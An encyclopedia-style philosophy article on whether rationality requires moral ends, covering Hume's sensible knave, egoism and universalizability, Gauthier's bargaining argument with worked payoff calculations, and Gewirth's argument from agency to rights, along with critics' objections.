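# Arguments that rationality alone requires moral ends

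## What it would mean for rationality to require morality

Some philosophers hold that rationality alone requires moral ends. On their view, an agent who reasoned well enough would, for that reason alone, come to accept moral principles and act on them. Cruelty and fraud would be mistakes of reasoning, somewhat like errors in arithmetic. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a moral end is a final goal that gives weight to other people's interests or rights for their own sake. A builder who uses sound cement because people will live in the house has a moral end, but one who uses it only because an inspector might call does not.

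The best-known defender of the idea is Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. More recent philosophers, including Alan Gewirth, Thomas Nagel, Christine Korsgaard, David Gauthier and Derek Parfit, have tried to argue from reason to morality, or part of the way, from quite different starting points. They all have to respond to David Hume (1711–1776), the Scottish philosopher who denied that reason sets any ends at all. A related modern claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.

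### Hume's challenge and the sensible knave

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for any desire or emotion. He held that reasoning traces either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Learning that one thing causes another won't move him either if he cares about neither. The impulse to act always comes from something other than reasoning, which only directs it. Since only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back, and reason supplies no impulses, it cannot hold a passion back. Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

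Hume had another argument, which does not depend on what moves people. He argued that a belief can be mistaken because it represents the world, whereas a passion represents nothing and so has nothing to get wrong. Anger is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not achieve their end. In both cases, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement, and the passion gives way once the judgement is corrected, as a longing for some fruit does when one learns that it tastes bad. Where there is no such fault, reasoning has nothing to correct, and so he thought that one could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason.

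Hume also wrote that it is not contrary to reason to knowingly prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good. His account therefore does not support the view that reason requires selfishness, since it requires neither prudence nor benevolence. He thought many people believe otherwise because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, cause so little felt disturbance that people mistake them for reasoning, which is also calm.

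The practical side of the challenge comes from the conclusion of Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume argued there that nearly every virtue benefits the person who has it. Temperance protects health, good manners win company, and generous feelings are pleasant in themselves and attract goodwill, whereas ambition attracts jealousy. He allowed one exception, justice. Society could not survive without respect for property, yet a single theft or breach of trust may enrich a man without doing society any noticeable damage. Hume's "sensible knave" sees this and thinks the wisest person is the one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

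*Hauptli's Lecture Supplement Introducing Ethical Egoism* (Hauptli, 2013) separates the question "Why should people be moral?" from the question "Why should I be moral?" A knave who free-rides on other people's honesty is asking only the second question. Telling him that everyone is better off when people deal honestly doesn't answer it, because he already agrees and hopes that others will stay honest.

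Hume conceded that it would be difficult to find an answer that the knave would think convincing. He still argued that honest people enjoy peace of mind, and that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation meet a temptation too large for them, overreach, and lose their reputation for good. Even a knave who is never caught, he added, has given up a character he could be content with in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws". A more careful knave can heed the warning about overreaching, and the other points will persuade only someone who already prefers a clear conscience to money. Hume seems to have known this. He wrote that a man whose heart does not rebel at villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, but he did not say that the man had reasoned badly. Anyone who thinks that rationality requires morality needs to explain what mistake the knave makes.

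### Three meanings of "rational"

A bookkeeper who calmly plans a profitable fraud may or may not be making a mistake, depending on what "rational" means. She will divert money from a pension fund over three years, has studied how the auditors work, and has good reason to expect to keep what she takes.

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. By this standard, a bookkeeper who embezzles skillfully does well, and she can be criticized only for choosing her means badly, for example by stealing from an account that the auditors will check in March. Instrumental rationality is not the same as selfishness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), the instrumental theory holds that a person ought to do whatever best satisfies her preferences, so someone who strongly wants other people to do well may have to make a sacrifice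 for which nothing will ever compensate her. A bookkeeper who stole just as efficiently in order to give every penny to a hospital would be equally rational in this sense.

If rationality is coherence among beliefs and desires, whether a bookkeeper who plans a fraud is irrational depends on what else she believes and wants. She might believe that auditors catch nearly everyone who tries this and also believe, on no evidence, that they will not catch her. Or she might want most to keep the trust of a colleague whom the fraud will ruin. Either conflict would make her irrational, but coherence does not require her to resolve it by giving up the fraud. She could just as well stop caring about the colleague. A bookkeeper with no such conflicts would count as rational even while planning the same fraud.

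We can judge the bookkeeper irrational for certain only if rationality means responsiveness to reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Suppose the pensioners' loss is a weighty normative reason to leave their money alone. A bookkeeper who gives it no weight is then failing to respond to a reason, even if her thinking is coherent and her plan is good. This richer sense of rationality, which includes having the right ends or responding correctly to the reasons there are, is called substantive rationality.

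That result depends entirely on the premise that the pensioners' loss counts for her, and that premise needs a defence. A philosopher who uses a thick notion of rationality, with concern for others built into the definition, can easily conclude that rationality requires morality. But the knave can answer that he never claimed to be rational in that sense, and a sceptic will look for the conclusion among the premises. The conclusion would be a real discovery if it followed from a thin notion of rationality, without that concern built in, but it is very hard to reach that way.

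The word "reason" needs the same care, because a statement like "Her reason was the money" explains what she did but leaves open whether the money justified it. In *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, Tilley (2004) examines the main argument for tying a person's moral requirements to her own desires. He notes that critics since 1958 have commonly charged that this argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "reason".

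### Four claims that people run together

"Rationality requires morality" can stand for any of these:

1. A moral principle follows from premises about rationality or agency.
2. Every rational agent must accept that principle.
3. Accepting the principle gives the agent some motive to follow it.
4. That motive wins against whatever else the agent wants.

A sound argument for a moral conclusion doesn't guarantee that a rational person must accept it, that accepting it will motivate her, or that she will act on that motivation. If the argument rests on a true premise that a rational person may doubt, the bookkeeper can reject the conclusion without reasoning badly. She may also accept that the fraud is wrong but feel no motivation to avoid it. Motivational internalism rules this out. It holds that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, but philosophers disagree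 about whether it is true. Even if she feels some reluctance, she may still make the transfer.

Hume described a motive this weak. He wrote that even if people's benevolence were too weak to move a hand or a finger, it would still make them prefer what helps mankind to what harms it when everything else was equal. Such people would have a moral motive, but almost any competing interest would outweigh it.

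The first two of the four claims are enough to show that the knave is mistaken, but predicting that a rational agent will in fact behave well takes all four. Every argument from Gauthier's to Parfit's has to be tested against each claim separately, because someone could follow every step of a valid derivation of a moral principle and still steal from a pension fund.

### Where reasons come from and whose they are

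Philosophers who agree that there are normative reasons disagree about their source. Subjectivism about reasons holds that all of an agent's reasons rest on what the agent wants, or would want if informed and coherent. Objectivism about reasons holds that some reasons come from facts about the things we want or want to avoid, such as what pain is like, rather than from our desires. For a subjectivist, the pensioners' loss gives the bookkeeper a reason to stop only if she cares about them, or would care if she were informed and her desires were coherent. An objectivist can hold that what it is like to be poor and old gives her a reason to stop the fraud, whatever she wants.

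Subjectivism and objectivism do not correspond to immorality and morality. A subjectivist might argue that every informed and coherent agent would end up caring about others. An objectivist might hold that only facts about a person's own welfare give that person reasons, which is a form of egoism. Sanford (2021) describes egoism as the theory that one's own good is the sole ultimate source of one's reasons.

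The egoist's reasons have a distinctive form. An agent-relative reason is one whose statement refers back to the person who has it, such as "it would help me". An agent-neutral reason is a reason anyone has to promote something, with no reference to who that person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, since the friendship is incidental and a call that cheered a stranger as much would be just as worth making. If the reason is that it would make the caller's own friend happy, it is agent-relative. Nagel drew the distinction in 1970 under the names "objective" and "subjective", and Parfit introduced the present terms in 1984. The older names are easy to confuse with objectivism and subjectivism about reasons,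 which are views about the source of reasons and are compatible with either form.

Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, sets the egoist's principle beside the utilitarian's. With the symbols partly spelled out, they run:

- Egoist: for every person *x* and every event *φ*, if *φ* tends to benefit *x*, then *x* has reason to promote *φ*.
- Utilitarian: for every person *x* and every event *φ*, if *φ* tends to maximise total utility, then *x* has reason to promote *φ*.

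Both principles apply to everyone, but *x* appears in the egoist's "if" clause and not in the utilitarian's. This difference determines whether people have aims in common. Buckland gives the example of two guests at a party with one beer left. They are rivals if each has a reason to drink it himself, but if each has a reason to see that somebody drinks it, either can achieve that shared aim by handing it to the other.

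But agent-relative reasons, such as "I promised" or "it would be good for my children", need not be selfish. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*, deontologists deny that morality is only a matter of making things go as well as possible, and they deny that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. So an argument against the knave has to end in a reason *for him* that involves somebody else's interests or rights, even if not everybody shares that reason.

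### Universalizability and the egoist's reply

The oldest way of trying to get there is through consistency. Universalizability is the requirement that what counts as a reason in one case counts in every relevantly similar case. Parents appeal to something like it when they ask a child, "How would you like it if somebody did that to you?" Put to the bookkeeper, the argument goes like this:

1. She holds that the fraud's benefit to her is a reason for her to commit it.
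2. By universalizability, whenever a fraud would benefit someone, that person has a reason to commit it.
3. So a rival who could profit by defrauding her has a reason to do so.
4. So she has a reason to help the rival, or at least to let the rival go ahead.

She does not want to be robbed, and the critic concludes that she must give up the claim she began with.

A rational egoist consistently pursues only her own good and grants that others have reason to pursue theirs. She accepts the first three steps but not the fourth. She can agree that her rival has a reason to rob her, while she has a reason to change the locks. Similarly, in chess, White must grant that Black has reason to win and would be wise to take a rook White has left undefended, but White has no reason to help and can hope that Black misses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same reply using an unnamed game,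 and counts universalizability among the tests that egoism passes, since the egoist prescribes the same thing for all people in relevantly similar situations. The fourth step would follow if the reason in the first had been agent-neutral, such as "this would benefit someone", but her reason was "this would benefit me". Generalising that gives everyone a reason to pursue their own benefit, but no reason to serve anyone else's.

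Critics have still looked for a contradiction in egoism. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) describes Brian Medlin's attempt from 1957. Medlin thought that ultimate moral principles express the speaker's attitudes. In his view, someone who says that everyone should look after himself alone is expressing a wish that Tom come out on top, a wish that Dick come out on top, and indifference to both of them, which nobody can sensibly combine. John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist need only hope that each person *tries* to come out on top, as a spectator at a game might.

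Jesse Kalin's egoist doesn't have even that hope. As Carlson explains, Kalin meant only that each person is rationally justified in acting from self-interest, not that it would be good or desirable if everyone did. This is the better answer, because an egoist with something to lose has no reason to wish rivals energy and luck, and the chess player certainly doesn't.

A related complaint is that egoism recommends the impossible. If a hockey game has one seat left and both A and B would enjoy it, then according to egoism, each of them should go. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the egoist offers no neutral ranking of outcomes in which both of them going is best. Egoism therefore puts A and B in conflict without contradicting itself.

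An egoist who replies this way does give up some uses of the principle, since egoists will rarely want to recommend it to others, blame people who fail to live by it, or cite it to justify themselves to their victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this may disqualify egoism as a *moral* theory. A rational egoist can accept that, because rational egoism is only a claim about what people have reason to do.

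The chess comparison also favors the egoist more than it seems to. Chess players have agreed to play, and they compete only within the rules. White may hope that Black overlooks the rook, but may not slide it to safety while Black is out of the room. The sensible knave would slide the rook. The comparison cannot settle whether people in general are opponents, or whether reason itself requires them to follow rules when nobody is looking, because those are the points in dispute. It does show that the egoist can be perfectly consistent. Persuading such an agent requires a further premise that makes another person's good or claim a reason for the egoist too.

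## From self-interest to fair dealing: Gauthier's bargaining argument

David Gauthier (1932–2023), a Canadian philosopher, tried to convince egoists that it is rational to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he started from weaker assumptions than most arguments from reason to morality do. He assumed only that people are instrumentally rational, and allowed that they might care nothing for anyone else. He argued that such people do better if they are disposed to deal fairly even when they could gain by cheating, and that fair dealing is therefore rational for them.

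Gauthier was a contractarian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement, and they trace the idea to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's "Foole", a forerunner of the sensible knave, asks whether it might be reasonable to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. Hobbes relied on a powerful sovereign to keep people to their word, but Gauthier wanted an answer to the Foole that would work without one.

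### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post. Each has to send a parcel before the other's arrives. They will never deal again, and neither courts nor gossip will trouble a cheat. Either can post an empty box. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results are worth this much to them:

| | Her partner posts the goods | Her partner posts an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **She posts the goods** | 2/3 for each | 0 for her, 1 for her partner |
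| **She posts an empty box** | 1 for her, 0 for her partner | 1/3 for each |

If her partner posts the goods, posting an empty box gets her 1 instead of 2/3. If her partner posts an empty box, doing the same gets her 1/3 instead of 0. So cheating is better by 1/3 whatever her partner does, and her partner can reason the same way. So both cheat and get 1/3 each, when honest dealing would have given them 2/3 each.

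Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, describes two armed people in a land without government. Both would be safer if both gave up the use of force, but each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. Any situation with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Two irrational people who laid down their arms would fare much better than two rational people who kept them.

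Police, reputation and repeated dealings can all put honesty in a person's interest, but they do so by changing the payoffs, which makes honesty ordinary prudence. Gauthier wanted to justify honesty without changing the payoffs. Some critics think this is incoherent, because if the payoffs already represent everything that governs a person's choices, nobody could rationally choose a smaller payoff. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that the payoffs need only represent what each person would choose if nobody else's decision affected the outcome. That leaves open what it is rational to do when two people's choices interact.

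### Two kinds of maximizer

Gauthier's main move was to ask what kind of person it is most advantageous to be. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever she expects to benefit her most, so she posts an empty box. A constrained maximizer posts the goods if the arrangement is close to a fair bargain and she expects to get more by cooperating than the 1/3 that everyone gets when nobody cooperates. She ignores the 1 that she could get by cheating. With these payoffs, she posts the goods if she thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to do so too. If she knows her partner is a cheat, she posts an empty box, as a straightforward maximizer would.

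Gauthier called his rule for a fair bargain minimax relative concession. Each party works out the most she could hope to gain from the deal and what proportion of that gain she would be giving up. The fair bargain makes the largest such proportion as small as possible. Suppose a joint venture could bring one partner up to £600 and the other up to £200, and that each £3 the first gives up leaves £1 for the second. The rule gives them £300 and £100, so both concede half. The bargaining also has to start from holdings that nobody acquired by making others worse off, a condition Gauthier adapted from John Locke and called the Lockean proviso. He thought people would not reliably keep a bargain that others had forced on them.

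Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, points out that the case for keeping bargains does not show that people should insist on fair ones. A strong partner could demand £500 in that venture and still keep the agreement. Gauthier replies that constrained maximizers refuse to cooperate on terms far from the fair ones, so a greedy partner loses the deal. This works if enough people refuse, but someone who has only one possible partner and needs the money may do better by accepting a poor share.

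Gauthier first supposed that everyone can tell whether others are straightforward or constrained maximizers. Since nobody trusts a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1/3 from every swap. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 when she meets another constrained maximizer and 1/3 otherwise. If a share *r* of the population is constrained, she can expect 1/3 + *r*/3, which is more than 1/3 as long as there is anyone like her to meet.

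Even this simple version has a gap. Mintoff notes that if two people will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, they may wait for each other indefinitely. Gauthier could instead define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers, but that definition is circular. Richmond Campbell proposed that such people might avoid this problem by looking for some independent trait in each other, such as a readiness to return a favour.

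### When people can only partly read each other

Nobody can read other people's characters perfectly, so Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether honesty is in a person's interest then depends on how often people misjudge each other, and the payoffs above are enough to work out the condition.

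Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer trusts a straightforward one, who recognises her and cheats her. As before, *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population. (Gauthier used *p* in his argument for the transparent case to mean the chance that others are constrained, which is *r* here.) Whenever trust fails, both sides post empty boxes and each get 1/3.

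A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 over that baseline each time she cooperates with one of her own kind, and loses 1/3 each time someone cheats her. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 each time she finds a victim. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- Constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximizer does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Collecting the terms in *q* gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing both sides by *rq* gives:

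***p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r***

If half the population is constrained, *r* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 3, so honest people must recognise each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat. If only a tenth is constrained, the right-hand side is 11. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, cheats must then succeed in fewer than about 9% of their meetings with honest people, however well honest people recognise each other.

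Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40, so the constrained maximizer does better. If only a tenth is constrained, she can expect 0.30 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.35. Out of a hundred strangers in that population, she would trust 8 honest people and 18 cheats. If she knew those odds, she would stop cooperating under her own rule and behave just like a straightforward maximizer. With these values of *p* and *q*, honesty is the better strategy only when more than a third of the population is constrained. So the argument gives people a much better reason to stay honest in an honest society than to be among the first to become honest.

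The calculation leaves out some mistakes, such as when one constrained maximizer trusts another who fails to recognise her and posts an empty box. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation and still found it defective. In Franssen's view, it applies only to a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, *r* is not fixed, because it depends on the others' choices. Mintoff similarly objects that Gauthier treats other people's choices as open when they decide whether to cooperate, but as settled when they decide what sort of people to be.

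### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Suppose the trader's partner went first, and the partner's parcel has arrived complete before the trader has posted hers. Her trustworthy character won her the deal, but she already has the benefit, and posting her goods now will only leave her worse off by 1/3. It may have been rational to become someone who would post them, but it is harder to see why it is rational to post them now.

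Derek Parfit gave an example in which it is rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. An armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not.

Gauthier answered that we should assess a choice by the disposition it comes from. If being constrained serves a person's ends better than being straightforward, in his view her constrained choices are rational, including those that leave her worse off. He called the idea of choosing a disposition a "heuristic device", and thought the important question was whether the disposition is a good one to have. A defender can add that Parfit's drugged man has stopped deliberating, whereas the trader still deliberates and posts the goods because she agreed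 to.

But it is unclear how the trader's disposition leads her to do this. If it is a mechanism she can no longer switch off, then, like the drug, it explains why she posts the goods but does not justify posting them. If she has instead come to want to keep her word for its own sake, posting the goods best satisfies her preferences, and she is not constraining herself. Gauthier needs her to be free to cheat, to see that cheating would serve her ends better, and to be rational in refusing. Anyone who defines rationality as doing what best serves one's ends will say that she is making a mistake, even if she was wise to acquire the disposition that leads her to make it.

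The two traders had made an actual agreement. Gauthier's moral rules are the ones that people *would* agree to if they bargained rationally, but no such bargain has taken place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, and the reply that the bargain is only a thought experiment to find out what practical reason requires. Gauthier wrote in 2013 that following such rules brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may be a good reason for someone who values voluntary association, but Gauthier set out to persuade people who might not value it.

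By then he had changed his mind about rationality itself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings, quotes a late essay in which he calls the orthodox maximizing theory "mistaken". He now held that rational people aim at Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning those where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This rules out both traders sending empty boxes, since each could have had 2/3, but it doesn't rule out a successful fraud, because the victim can do better only if the cheat does worse. Gauthier therefore added a principle for choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes, called maximin proportionate gain. It compares what proportion of their possible gain from cooperation each person gets, and selects the outcome where the smallest proportion is as large as possible. In the postal swap, that is the outcome where both people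 post the goods.

Sugden offers some independent support for this reasoning. Two football teammates must choose, without speaking, whether to play a pass to the left or to the right. If both choose left, the chance of a goal is 10%. If both choose right, it is 11%, and if they choose differently it is zero. Obviously both should choose right. Yet if each asks only what is best for him to do given what he expects of the other, he gets no answer, because his best choice is whichever side the other chooses. They need to ask "What should *we* do?" Sugden reads constrained maximization as a variant of this "team reasoning", though Gauthier had rejected that approach for games like the footballers'.

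Unlike the footballers, however, the traders do not share a goal. A trader who already has her partner's goods can understand the question "What should we do?" and still decline to ask it. Gauthier's later theory explains more easily why posting the goods is rational, but only because it starts from a conception of rationality that the knave has no obvious reason to accept. Much of the appeal of the 1986 argument was that it started from the conception the knave already held.

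### Seeming trustworthy

A straightforward maximizer could more simply pretend to be a constrained one. Gauthier answered by appealing to translucency. If people can partly see through each other, a faker will lose more good deals than an honest person will. If fakers won trust as easily as honest people do, *p* and *q* in the formula would be equal and their ratio would be 1. The right-hand side never falls below 2, even when everybody else is honest, so faking would always be the better strategy.

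How well people detect cheats varies from one pair to the next. When a gifted liar deals with her victims, *q* is high, so on Gauthier's account she has little reason to be honest with them. People also tend to learn to read each other by dealing with each other, so they often have to extend some trust before they develop the translucency that was supposed to justify it.

Mintoff observes that the argument compares only two of the possible dispositions, so it shows at most that one is better than the other. Suppose some people always post the goods, whatever they think of their partner. A constrained maximizer who meets one of them posts the goods and gets 2/3. Someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers but cheats unconditional cooperators would get 1 instead, and would lose nothing elsewhere if constrained maximizers still accepted her. A knave could also keep every ordinary promise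 and commit a single fraud when the prize is very large.

### A constraint without a moral end

Even if every step of the argument worked, Gauthier's trader would not have acquired a moral end. Her final goals have not changed, though she has accepted a limit on how she pursues them. Her partner's interests help explain why she posts the goods, but only because people who ignored such interests would get fewer deals. A builder who uses sound cement in case an inspector calls is in a similar position, except that a constrained maximizer would use it even if she knew no inspector was coming.

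The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections of this kind. Anita Superson argues that Gauthier answers the sceptic who asks why she should act morally, but not the one who is willing to act morally and sees no need for moral motives. Nicholas Southwood objects that a person who broke Gauthier's rules would have reason to be angry with herself for acting irrationally, but not to feel guilt towards her victim. In reply, Gauthier could point to his picture of the "liberal individual", whose character develops through living among fair-dealing people. He expected people who cooperate successfully, as the members of an orchestra do, to become attached to one another and to the activity. Many people probably do, but this is a prediction about human psychology. Someone who kept her agreements all her life without becoming fond of anybody would not be reasoning badly by Gauthier's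 standard.

One advantage of Gauthier's argument is that it appeals only to what the agent already wants, so nobody has to explain why a rational person would care about its conclusion. But the conclusion holds only for rational agents who can judge well enough whether others are honest, who have enough honest people around them, and who stand to gain from dealing with them.

### People with nothing to offer

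A constrained maximizer cooperates only where she expects to gain. If another person has nothing to offer and cannot harm her, she has no reason to cooperate and can take what she likes from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those whom this reasoning could exclude from justice altogether. The Lockean proviso does not protect them, because it restrains only people who mean to cooperate with each other. Among those who do bargain, the proviso removes advantages gained by past domination, but differences in natural talent can produce domination again.

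Defenders have tried to include more people in the bargain. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with suitable help, so that others gain by including them. For the rest he proposes a social insurance scheme, which everyone would join because anyone might one day need it. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and someone who knows she is healthy has little reason to pay the same premium as someone who is already ill. Anita Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis argue that people who depend on others' care contribute something valuable by trusting their carers, since a society with more trust spends less on enforcing its agreements. This argument protects more people, but it still makes their protection depend on being useful to others.

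Andrew Cohen suggests that contractors could protect third parties. Bob might refuse to deal with Jane unless she agrees to treat his dog, Rosko, as having moral standing of its own. Jane would then owe duties to Rosko as well as to Bob. But the arrangement would do nothing for a stray dog or a person for whom nobody had bargained.

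## From purposive action to rights: Gewirth's principle of generic consistency

Gauthier's argument gives a strong person no reason to deal fairly with someone who has nothing to offer. Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), an American philosopher, wanted a morality that would protect everyone who acts, however weak. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he asked what a person commits herself to whenever she does something on purpose, rather than what she gains by treating others well. He argued that she commits herself to respecting other people's rights, so anyone who acts and denies those rights contradicts herself.

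### The argument in seven steps

Suppose a thief is waiting outside a shop with a knife. She is deciding whether to rob the shopkeeper when he comes out with the day's takings. Gewirth's argument runs in the first person, so she can apply each step to herself:

1. "I act for a purpose." Nobody is forcing the thief to be there. She would be robbing the shopkeeper in order to get his money.
2. "I regard my purpose as good." She thinks the money is worth the trouble and the risk, though she need not think that robbery is morally good.
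3. "My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I need them whatever my purposes are." If she were tied up or starving, she could hardly rob anyone, and she could hardly do much else either.
4. "I must have freedom and well-being." If a rival were about to lock her in a cellar, she could not regard that as acceptable.
5. "I have rights to freedom and well-being." She must therefore hold that the rival, like everyone else, ought at least to leave them alone.
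6. "I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes." She does not have them because she is clever or because she owns a knife.
7. "All agents with purposes have these rights." The shopkeeper has purposes too, such as getting home with his money. She must grant him the rights she claims for herself, and robbing him would violate them.

Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency. It requires each agent to "act in accord with the generic rights" of her recipients as well as her own. Recipients are the people her action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being, which every kind of action requires.

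According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Basic well-being includes life, health, food and shelter. Gewirth also counted as part of well-being whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being the victim of theft or broken promises, and whatever expands them, such as education and self-esteem. A robbery at knifepoint would coerce the shopkeeper, endanger his life and take his savings. The principle also requires agents to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, when they can do so without comparable sacrifice.

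### What an agent must accept

Gewirth called his procedure the dialectically necessary method. A claim is dialectically necessary if an agent must accept it or else deny that she is an agent. White (2020), in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, contrasts this method with an ordinary argument about colours. Someone who says that red is her favourite colour has to agree that blue is not. But she could take back what she said about red, and other people may have no favourite colour. Gewirth wanted a starting point that nobody who acts can take back.

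With this method he hoped to respect Hume's warning that facts alone never yield an "ought". He argued that the thief herself, as someone with purposes, has to claim a right to freedom; he did not infer that she has the right from the fact that she needs freedom. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, the argument therefore proves only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, because a rational agent ought to do whatever she is rationally justified in thinking she ought to do.

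His most persistent defender is Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher at Durham University, whose book *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) carries an approving foreword by Gewirth. As Beyleveld explains in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, the book divides the argument into three stages:

- Stage I (steps 1 to 4): an agent must accept that she ought to defend the things she needs for acting against interference that she does not want.
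- Stage II (step 5): she must hold that she has a right to them.
- Stage III (steps 6 and 7): she must grant the same right to all agents.

Researchers have since checked a formal version of the argument by computer, but such a check cannot settle whether agents must accept the premises, which is what most critics dispute.

### Whether the thief must value freedom in general

People often pursue things they think are bad. A man may cheat on his taxes while believing it is wrong, or eat a second bowl of ice cream he knows he will regret. Gewirth answers that "good" in step 2 means only "worth going after" by whatever standard the agent is using at the time. That makes the step hard to deny but limits what follows from it. If the thief calls the money good only in the sense that she wants it enough to pursue it, then her freedom is a necessary good only in the sense that she needs it to get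 what she wants. Any authority her rights have over other people has to come from a later step.

Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, doubts that every agent has to value freedom and well-being even in this sense. His example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. Zeke may want to worship Baal for as long as he lives without wanting to live longer in order to worship, and then he need not value his life. He needs freedom to worship Baal but has no use for freedom to worship a rival god such as Marduk. If Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements, Zeke would be content for the high priests to move his body with electrodes in his brain.

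Gewirth's defenders reply that freedom is a single general ability to control one's own conduct, and that Zeke uses the same ability whichever god he chooses. This is somewhat plausible if freedom means a person's inner power of choice, but hardly plausible if it means freedom from outside interference, since a law can allow one religion and ban another.

Bauhn (2024) offers a different defence in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*. A prudent agent knows that her purposes may change, so she wants to be able to succeed in action generally, not just in what she is doing now. It is sensible for a thief to want this, for example, since she may one day want to open a shop. But Bauhn takes his idea of prudence from Aristotle, who thought it concerned living well over a whole life, and Hume denied that reason requires anyone to care about that. If Gewirth's argument needs this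 kind of prudence, it assumes more than that an agent is consistent and has a purpose.

Regan's other example is Joan, who wants to be dead. She has to be alive to act on this desire, but she need not value being alive even as a means, because if she were dead she would already have what she wants. Beyleveld's version of stage I can accommodate her. It requires an agent to defend what she needs for acting *unless* she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act, and Joan is willing.

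Most thieves are more like Bauhn's agent than like Zeke, so stage I is fairly plausible for them. But stage I must also hold for Zeke if the conclusion is to bind every agent.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

In Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he proves step 5 by supposing that an agent denies it and deriving a contradiction. The thief's version would run:

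1. "I must have freedom and well-being." (She has already accepted this.)
2. "I have no right to them." (This is the denial that Gewirth wants to refute.)
3. "So it is not the case that other people ought to leave them alone."
4. "So other people may take them away."
5. "So it is permissible that I do not have them."

The last line contradicts the first. She cannot give up the first line without ceasing to see herself as an agent, so she has to give up her denial and claim the right.

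Alasdair MacIntyre attacked this step in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that claiming a right to something is quite different from claiming to need or want it. If the thief has a right to her freedom, other people ought not to interfere with it, but that does not follow from her needing it. MacIntyre added that the kind of good makes no difference. White replies that this remark shows that MacIntyre missed Gewirth's central distinction, between goods that an agent merely happens to want and goods that she needs for any action. But MacIntyre could have seen the distinction and thought it irrelevant. A need that an agent cannot escape is more serious than a passing wish, but that does not obviously give other people a duty.

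Martin Golding objected that the argument uses "must" and "may" in different senses. The thief "must" have freedom in the way that a cook must have heat, whereas saying that others "may" take it away gives them moral permission. If the senses differ in this way, lines 1 and 5 do not conflict. Gewirth answered that both words express what the agent requires from her own standpoint, for the sake of her own purposes. This restores the contradiction but weakens her conclusion, which is now only that others may not lock her up as far as *her* purposes are concerned. The rival with the cellar can accept this and still see no reason to let her go.

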